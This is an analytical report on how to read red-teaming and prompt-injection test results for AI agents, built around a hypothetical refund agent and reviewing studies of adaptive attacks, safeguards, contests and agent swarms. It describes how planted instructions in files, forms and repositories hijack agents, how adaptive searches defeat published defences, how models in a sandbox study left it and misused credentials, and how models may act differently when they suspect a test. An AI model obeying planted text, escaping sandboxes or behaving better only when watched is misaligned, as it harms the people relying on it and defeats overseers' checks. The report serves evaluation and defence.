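Grading errors may not cancel out when a buyer compares two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. For one system, most of the errors are failed attacks counted as successes. For the other, most are successful attacks counted as failures. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer although both are equally vulnerable.

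Comparing success rates can mislead even more when the numbers of attempts differ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and a rival had 31%. The first method's result was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the rival's on only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

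Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of a high score could come from repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak. At a setting that made its responses highly variable, the model gave at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different grader. Some of the requests were also poor tests of safety. Of ten meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did.

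Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small models, using the same 50 requests and three grading methods. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time when the grader counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers inspected 50 responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had merely translated the request back into English.

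Changing the search procedure also reversed the ranking of two attacks. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially beat one that uses a fictional story by 64% to 32%. After Nguyen and colleagues gave the story attack more responses and the rewriting attack fewer starting points and responses, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They did not repeat the full experiment or validate their graders independently, so the exact figures are uncertain.

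A seller's own results may not be comparable over time, for the same reason. If the refund agent's measured rate falls from 4% in March to 1% in June, the agent may have improved, or the testers may have made fewer attempts per scenario or switched graders. The retailer could ask the testers to regrade the March transcripts with the June grader, which would at least separate a change in the agent from a change in grading.

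### Attacks outside the tested set

Even with perfect grading and independent tests, the 3/*n* limit applies only to attacks that arise in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose every test used typed English, and the refund agent always obeys instructions in a photographed receipt. The agent could pass 5,000 tests and still fail every time a thief sends such a photograph. More tests in typed English would lower the limit but would not reduce the thief's chance of success.

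This matters more for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. Most customers don't choose their words to make the agent fail, so a random sample of past conversations is a reasonable guide to future ones, at least until the product or its customers change. An attacker, however, looks for whatever the testers left out. Kaur states mathematically that passing every test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless some assumption links the tests to that use.

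Kaur also compared the wording of two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity, prompts in the public sets scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. This doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, because most of the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

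Random sampling lets testers estimate or limit the probability of failures they haven't yet imagined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the chance that the next interaction will contain a new type of failure. The researchers tried their method in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each with 3,000 random draws from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, so they knew the correct answer every time. A simpler estimate divides the number of failure types that appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If 5,000 sampled conversations contained three such types, the chance of a new type in the next conversation would be about 0.06%. Both methods need tests that come from the same population as later use, and an attacker can choose inputs from outside that population.

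### What one failure proves

If a tester gets the refund agent to pay a forbidden refund and can repeat it, the agent has a weakness. The seller can dispute only how much it matters. No number of failed attacks can prove that the agent has no weakness, because the upper bound on the success rate, 3/*n*, shrinks as *n* grows but never reaches zero. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming used to demonstrate a weakness as an "existence proof", and their criticism of success rates doesn't apply to it.

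A single failure proves much less about how often the agent fails. Kaur considers 520 tests meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Passing every test favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Failing exactly one still favours it by about 7 to 1, because an agent with a 1% rate would normally fail about five times. The retailer should want the failure repaired whichever rate is correct, but one failure in 520 tests may be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than no failures in 20.

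The same reasoning shows how much evidence of safety a pass provides. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptably safe ones. An unsafe agent then has a 10% chance of passing and a safe one has a 90% chance, so a safe agent is nine times as likely to pass. If the retailer initially thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should put the chance that the agent is unsafe at 10% after a pass. A team that broke 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of safe ones would succeed more often, but a safe agent would be only 1.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, and the chance that the agent is unsafe would still be 40% after a pass.

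Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and a real red team would have to measure its own. It could attack copies of the refund agent that have known weaknesses, such as a missing refund cap, and count how many of the copies it breaks. The share of safe agents that it breaks is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that those agents are safe.

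## Experiments that change the configuration

If the refund agent resisted 5,000 attacks in the seller's test configuration, the retailer still has to estimate how the agent would have done in the retailer's own configuration. Experiments that keep the attacks the same and change one part of the product can help. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 concern coding and browser agents, so the exact rates are a poor guide to refund agents, but the experiments do show which changes matter. Some changes made no measurable difference, while one was associated with a fall in the attack success rate from 87% to 13%.

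### Safeguards on and off

The most detailed comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All the attacks were prompt injections. For coding, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. Gray Swan also attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen, and Anthropic used its own attacks on agents that browse the web.

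Each test compared the model with and without the product's protections. In the first three rows below, the protection is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the last row, it is auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The figures are success rates per attempt with the "thinking" setting on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts.

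| Test | Attempts | Fable 5.1, off and on | Opus 5, off and on | Sonnet 5, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 2.68%, 0.39% | 0.3%, 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 8,000 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 90.93%, 18.21% | 19.47%, 15.76% |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 0.18%, 0.18% | 2.25%, 1.46% |
| Browser use | 1,100 | 2.64%, 0% | 2.09%, 0% | 0.28%, 0% |

With the stronger attacker, the probes stopped 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. A seller can't measure a safeguard on one model and assume the same reduction on another. Adding the probes also changed which of the three models was safest in that test, from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1.

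The zeros for browser use are encouraging, because without safeguards attackers succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1. But the ten attempts at each scenario may not be independent, so the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate could be from 0.27%, if all 1,100 attempts were independent, to 2.7%, if the ten attempts at each scenario always gave the same result.

Anthropic's browser product always runs the probes, so the 2.64% figure applies to a configuration its customers can't use. The figure is more relevant to a company that builds a browser agent on the same model and adds no protection of its own.

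The interface a model works through can affect an attack's success more than safeguards do. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, the attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, and safeguards only reduced that to 57.1%. But safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to a later VentureBeat article. Passing a red-team test in Cursor's editor is therefore weak evidence that an agent that clicks through web pages is secure, even if both use the same model.

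OpenAI has published less that a buyer could use in this way. VentureBeat found that the GPT-5.5 system card covered prompt injection only through connections to outside services, using attacks that OpenAI already knew. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools or outside content, and a refund agent faces both kinds.

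### When a safeguard changes the model

One of Anthropic's safeguards seems to have made Fable 5.1 easier to attack. When a classifier detects a request that might help with hacking, it sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

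If *a* is the share of requests that go to the older model, the product's attack success rate is

*a* × *r*(older model) + (1 − *a*) × *r*(newer model).

The weighted average here is 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0%, or about 9.3%, close to the measured rate. With the same two rates, a customer whose work triggered the classifier only 10% of the time would have an overall rate of about 1%. This is a rough estimate, since the requests that trigger the classifier may also be the easiest to attack.

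On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, the older model did about as well as the newer one. Attackers succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models, which may partly explain why the older model did worse against it.

The newer Fable 5.2 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and Opus 5.5 does so for most cybersecurity tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A scope statement that names only the chosen model could therefore omit the model that answered most of the testers' requests.

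### The same model in different software

In 2025, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which argues for attacking whole systems because real attackers often combine simple prompts with weaknesses in ordinary software. In one of the report's cases, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which a test of the model alone would have missed. The report draws on professional experience and doesn't compare configurations under controlled conditions, but later experiments have made such comparisons.

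*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agents, the open-source personal agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The attacker planted instructions in a file that the agent consults as standing guidance. The attack succeeded in 26 of 30 cases in OpenClaw (86.7%) and four of 30 in Claude Code (13.3%). The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at roughly 70% to 95% for OpenClaw and 5% to 30% for Claude Code.

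Claude Code also completed its task in only 11 of the 30 cases, compared with 25 for OpenClaw. An agent that stops early gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but this probably explains only part of the difference in successful attacks, which fell by 85% while completed tasks fell by 56%. A buyer should still ask for both task completions and successful attacks, because a refund agent that refuses every refund would pass any test of wrongful payments.

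Changing the model inside OpenClaw had a smaller effect than changing the agent. The same type of attack succeeded in 60.0% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 96.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference of 37 percentage points, compared with 73 points between the two agents running Sonnet 4.5.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) also compared coding agents, using repositories that contained hidden malicious instructions. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode. Attacks succeeded most often, and agents gave the fewest warnings, when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests. This was true in all four combinations of agent and model, although the attack success rate varied a good deal between agents. Testers could reasonably use one product's results to decide which tasks to attack first in another.

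An overall score can hide an agent's weakness against one category of attack. *HarnessSafe* (2026) scored seven agents on attacks that persist in places such as memory, shared files and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs). Codex had the best overall score, 62.3, and led in five of the seven categories. On skills, however, it came last with 47.0, while Claude Code led with 70.0. The overall ranking would mislead a company whose staff install many skills.

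Some agents in *HarnessSafe* were not fully compatible with some of the tests, and the study does not treat the resulting lack of successful attacks as evidence of safety. Certifiers need the same rule. If a broken returns form in the test keeps a planted instruction from reaching the refund agent, the attempt should count as void, not as a pass.

The surrounding software also affects how secure an agent's own code is. Endor Labs, a software security company, runs the Agent Security League, which tests whether agents' code works and whether it also passes security checks. Francis, in *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark 2026*, compiled the League's results, which include two models that ran in more than one agent:

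| Model | Agent | Code that works | Code that works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Cursor | 72.6% | 29.0% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |

The last column divides the fourth by the third. GPT-5.5 produced secure solutions slightly more often in Cursor than in Codex, but only because it produced working solutions far more often. A larger share of the working solutions from Codex were secure. Endor Labs did not publish the agents' exact versions. The tests involved no attacker, so the results provide no evidence about prompt injection.

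### Permissions, tools and data sources

Researchers have tested permissions less directly. Most agent studies remove human approval, because nobody can approve thousands of actions by hand. *Step-Zero Attack* (2026), for example, ran seven coding agents with six models each and approved every tool call automatically, which it describes as standard practice. These studies show what an agent does when nobody checks it. A customer whose staff read each request carefully should do better, but Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic recognises that constant requests can tire people and make them less attentive.

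One benchmark in Francis's review compares permission settings across five agents and 11 scenarios. The benchmark's makers worked out the results from the products' documentation and did not run the agents, so the comparison is not an experiment. Under default settings, the agents would allow all 11 actions. Under strict settings, they would detect attempts to read secrets and ask before running a risky command, but would still allow new tool servers, tampered tools and risky software packages. The benchmark is a useful list of things to test, but weak evidence of how the agents would behave.

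The way a product's actions are approved can also change while the product keeps its name. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes how auto mode became the default in Claude Code in mid-August 2026, replacing requests for human approval with a classifier. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against auto mode with Opus 5, and none succeeded. wunderwuzzi later made a targeted attack succeed in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Whatever the tests of auto mode found, a company that approved Claude Code in July because a person checked each risky action would need to recheck its settings.

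Customers also control the product's data sources. IssueTrojanBench, another study in Francis's review, hid malicious requests in the material that Cursor, Claude Code and Codex read when fixing software. The requests succeeded in 72.2% of runs when they were in ordinary text, such as a bug report or a PDF, but in only 16.7% when they were in minor details such as an image's description. If the refund agent's testers planted instructions only in the descriptions of customers' photographs, a low success rate would be little evidence that the agent resists instructions in the comment box on the returns form.

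Written instructions can have a large effect too. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, an experiment in which six Claude models did routine maintenance inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something useful for the task, such as a login credential, lay outside the permitted area. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that giving the models a description of the sandbox and six written rules made them leave it 68% to 96% less often. Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios, while the newest models did so in about 2% or less.

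Siren has no attacker, so it measures how often an agent oversteps on its own, which is close to what AIUC-1's tests of tool calls are meant to find. If the seller's instructions include rules against this and a customer replaces those instructions with its own text, the seller's result could be far too optimistic for that customer. Results also vary between models, so a rule that works well on one may not be enough on another.

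### New versions under an old name

Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension separate the effect of a new model from that of new safeguards, although a customer would receive either as an update to the same extension. Anthropic ran four models with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved safeguards. The automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to work. With the old safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate from 10.8% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4.5 and improving the safeguards reduced it to 1.9%.

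Model updates often improve resistance to prompt injection, but by very different amounts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives attack success rates from the Gray Swan benchmark for attackers with 15 attempts. The rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but only from 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models sold as GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, so "Runs on GPT-5.6" is too vague for a certificate.

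An update can also reduce one risk and increase another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection evaluation. But in tests of agents without the additional product safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The retailer, whose main worry is planted text, might welcome that trade-off, but a company that offers a coding agent to the public might not.

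Sellers seldom change only the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists ways the model behaves differently from Opus 5 and suggests changes to prompts and surrounding software. A seller that follows this advice will change the prompts along with the model, so a retest can show whether the new product is safer but not which change made the difference.

Even professional testers can miss a change in default settings. For earlier system cards, Gray Swan ran tests labelled "without thinking" in which newer Claude models were using thinking, because the default had changed. Thinking has a large and inconsistent effect on the results. In the computer-use test without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without. In the harder coding test, attacks succeeded slightly more often with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%). A seller that turns thinking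 off to save money therefore changes its product's resistance to attack, and has to test the product to find out whether it has become more or less vulnerable.

A seller's quarterly figure can rise even if its model hasn't changed. Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in the September system card for Fable 5.1. By September, the reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results also included requests that classifiers sent to other models.

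### When the model recognises a test

All these experiments used artificial tasks, and a model may behave differently when it detects one. In Siren, the written reasoning of the four newest models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newest models also misused what they found outside the sandbox in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The researchers don't know whether training or suspicion of a test made the newer models more careful.

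A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the measured rate of misuse and *s* the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. If it never misbehaves when it suspects one, all the misuse comes from the other scenarios, where the rate is

*m* / (1 − *s*).

If *m* is 1.6% and *s* is 67%, the top of both ranges, the rate in unsuspected scenarios would be 4.8%, three times the measured rate. That is still well below the rate for Mythos 5, so this kind of suspicion could explain only part of the improvement.

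The calculation assumes that the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion. Anthropic found internal signs of awareness that Mythos 5.1 had not put into words, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. If the model were actually suspicious in 90% of scenarios, the same measured rate would imply a rate of 16% in the scenarios where it was not.

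The opposite error is also possible, since a model that thinks a payment service is fake might spend more freely. Siren can't establish which error is more common in business products. Exame notes that its rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, partly because Anthropic ran the models without their product safeguards.

The refund agent is most likely to recognise a test in a mock deployment with obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User, a catalogue of three products or a payment tool with "sandbox" in its name. Testers can remove these clues, add realistic orders and search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test. They can also mix attacks with ordinary enquiries, so that the agent doesn't receive only fraudulent requests. These steps aren't needed to test a refund cap enforced by the payment service.

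### Carrying a result to another configuration

In these experiments, the effect of each change depended on the rest of the system. So if the seller measured 1%, the retailer can't multiply that figure by a standard factor to account for a different model or a missing filter. The seller's result is most useful to a customer with the same model, agent software, instructions and safeguards, and no additional tools or data sources. If any of these changes, the original test mainly helps in choosing attacks for the next test.

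That next test can be fairly small. The seller could replay 300 of the original attacks, chosen from many families, against the retailer's configuration. By the rule of three, that would usually reveal a failure rate of 1%.

Replaying identical attacks also makes the comparison more sensitive, because the testers can ignore attacks that gave the same result in both configurations. Suppose three attacks succeeded only against the seller's configuration and 15 only against the retailer's. If the two were equally vulnerable, each of those 18 attacks would be as likely to have succeeded against one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The retailer would have good evidence that its configuration is more vulnerable, though it would still need to examine the 15 attacks to find out which setting was responsible.

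## Experiments that change the attacker

Replaying the seller's attacks against the retailer's configuration shows how the settings affect those attacks, but thieves can write new ones. To measure how much this matters, researchers have left an agent unchanged and given the attacker more skill, attempts or information. In several of these experiments, most of the new attacks succeeded against agents that had resisted nearly every known one.

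### The US government's test on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public framework for testing prompt injection, made by researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, an AI agent has an ordinary task, but some of the material it reads contains planted instructions to carry out a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

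*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the most resistant to hijacking, and the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

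The new attacks were designed for the workspace but also worked in the other three environments. Thieves may therefore not need to know much about the retailer's refund agent. They could practise on another shop's agent that uses the same model.

CAISI also found that, across five harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Some tasks must have been much harder than others. For example, the rate would be exactly 80% if attacks eventually succeeded on four tasks and never succeeded on the fifth.

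The tasks also differed in how much harm they would cause. CAISI points out that a low success rate for stealing a user's files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email. A refund agent's results should likewise list wrongful refunds separately from errors such as wrong delivery dates.

### Published defences and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to suit the target's defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attacks against 12 published defences. These included warnings or markers added to the prompt, training on examples of attacks, filters around the model, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

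The researchers tested the agent defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A model proposed text to plant, the defended agent ran, and a second model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The first model used that feedback to improve the text, and the search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's stock attack for some of the models and defences.

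| Model and defence | Stock attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, nothing added | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with markers around trusted text | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, nothing added | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with MELON, which runs the task twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 20 |
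| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

A tester with only the stock attack would have given four of these six systems a perfect score. The medians cover only the scenarios that the search eventually broke, so the search broke about half of GPT-5 Mini's 75%, or 38% of all scenarios, within 58 queries. Testers could therefore report a rate of 0%, 38% or 75% for the same model, depending on which attack they used and when they stopped.

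Information about the defence also helped the attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search defeated MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with the published description and the implementation. Keeping the defence secret gave some protection, but far too little to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attacked, while the search broke 69% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted the full set. The best of them broke 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. So if a report describes the people who attacked the refund agent only as "experts", readers can't tell how skilled they were.

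These experiments show that the defences can fail, but not how often an ordinary attacker would get past them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of work, but their protection, like that of a payment cap in ordinary code, doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

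### Gray Swan's public competitions

Gray Swan runs a website called Arena, where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. In March and April 2025 it held a month-long contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and contestants made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had targeted.

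The success rate for the whole contest could be 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%, depending on how it is calculated. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. The paper's own overall rate is 12.7%, which appears to be higher because it divides by user sessions. The 100% figure is the share of target behaviours that at least one participant eventually produced.

Success also depended on where the attackers could put their text. Attacks through planted content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a wrongful refund, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. Testers who only posed as customers in the chat could miss most of what an attacker might do through a returns form.

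Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, they succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

A second contest required contestants to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at that low rate, contestants broke 13 of Opus 4.5's 37 scenarios, or 35%, in about 12,000 attempts.

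For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contestants were not obviously running out of ideas when the contest closed. But the conditions favoured them, because they could read the conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, which doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several turns.

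The researchers also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none taken from tests of the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If a certifier builds its attack library mostly from past tests of weak products, a strong product will pass easily, and the certifier will learn little about how it would fare against attackers skilled enough to threaten it. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would make a harder test than several hundred that beat only Qwen.

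CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests partly because leading models increasingly resist the attacks in fixed tests. Evaluators therefore need people who are trying to find new attacks.

### Results by number of attempts

Some laboratories now report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, which makes it easier to see how much persistence helps an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. As with CAISI's tasks, some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others.

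Later models did far better. According to Schneier, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.2% of single attempts, and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts in July 2026. Attackers beat Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The benchmark may have changed since Opus 4.5 was tested, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

These rates still depend on the attacks used. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the July benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment without extra safeguards. The tasks also differed, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap.

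*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) provides a closer comparison. It tested four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. An attack that explored many revisions of a request and kept the promising ones succeeded for 11.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Three model graders voted on each apparent success, which should have removed some false positives.

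### Attackers built on current models

The clearest evidence about the attacker's skill comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026), which kept the targets fixed and changed the model that wrote the attacks. Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario in teams of two. They shared notes, looked at one another's best attacks and had up to 320 attempts between them.

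In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the attackers had to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the right inputs. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded. The first three columns of results cover the first 150 attempts, and the last covers all 320.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Argon, all attempts |
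|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A certifier that used Gemini 3.8 Flash to attack Gemini 4 Argon could have reported about 15,000 attempts and no successes. By the rule of three, that would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.02% per attempt. Yet the stronger attacker went on to break 34 of the same 100 scenarios. The limit was valid only for attacks that the weaker model could write, and more attempts by that model might not have helped much. (A separate run with the weaker attacker gave a success rate of about 1%.)

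Attackers also did better when they could learn from experience with the target. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Argon attackers broke 66% of scenarios within 150 attempts with a prepared list of strategies and 65% without one. When they started without a list but could record what worked, they broke 95%. Testers who start from scratch in every scenario may therefore underestimate what a thief can learn from a few weeks with the refund agent.

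These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The actions were mostly harmless, so they were less likely to trigger a refusal than an instruction to steal data would be. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues ran a smaller test on AgentDojo with those protections on and a different attacking model. Their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with two for a publicly available adaptive attack.

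These experiments tested no Claude or OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. It is unknown whether that result would hold if a swarm of current models attacked.

Human red teams are finding the strongest models harder to break. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new prompt-injection scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill to set up, and fewer people are both able and willing to make them.

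Kurakin and colleagues think human red teaming may be close to its limit on some models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A clean result from a human team is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, unless the team also had strong automated attackers.

### What a fixed library can show

A library of scenarios based on real incidents, such as AIUC's, is a sensible way to check whether an agent repeats failures that have already hurt somebody. But unless the testers also adapt the attacks to each agent, a pass mainly shows that the agent resists known attacks.

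A fixed library of attacks also becomes easier to resist as developers train their models on similar material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company trained Beam partly on jailbreak and prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan. This should make Beam safer, but if Beam later passed a test made of similar tasks, the retailer would have less reason to expect the same resistance to an unfamiliar attack. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

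A fixed attack library is still useful. Most people who try to cheat a refund agent will probably copy a trick from a forum and give up after a few refusals, unlike researchers with 16 cooperating models. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but they concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. A fixed library cheaply tests protection against such attacks, and because it doesn't change, the seller can compare one quarter's result with the next.

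The shop can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker who needs 150 attempts is much less dangerous if the shop closes an account after five suspicious refund requests. Testers can also update the attack library in each quarterly round with attacks that have appeared since the last one.

This reply is strongest while skilled attackers keep their methods to themselves. In the second Gray Swan contest, one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In four of the five most widely useful attack families, one person had written all the attacks, with a different person for each family. Once a skilled attacker publishes a template, unskilled thieves can use it too, and a shop that tests quarterly could be exposed for up to three months until its next test.

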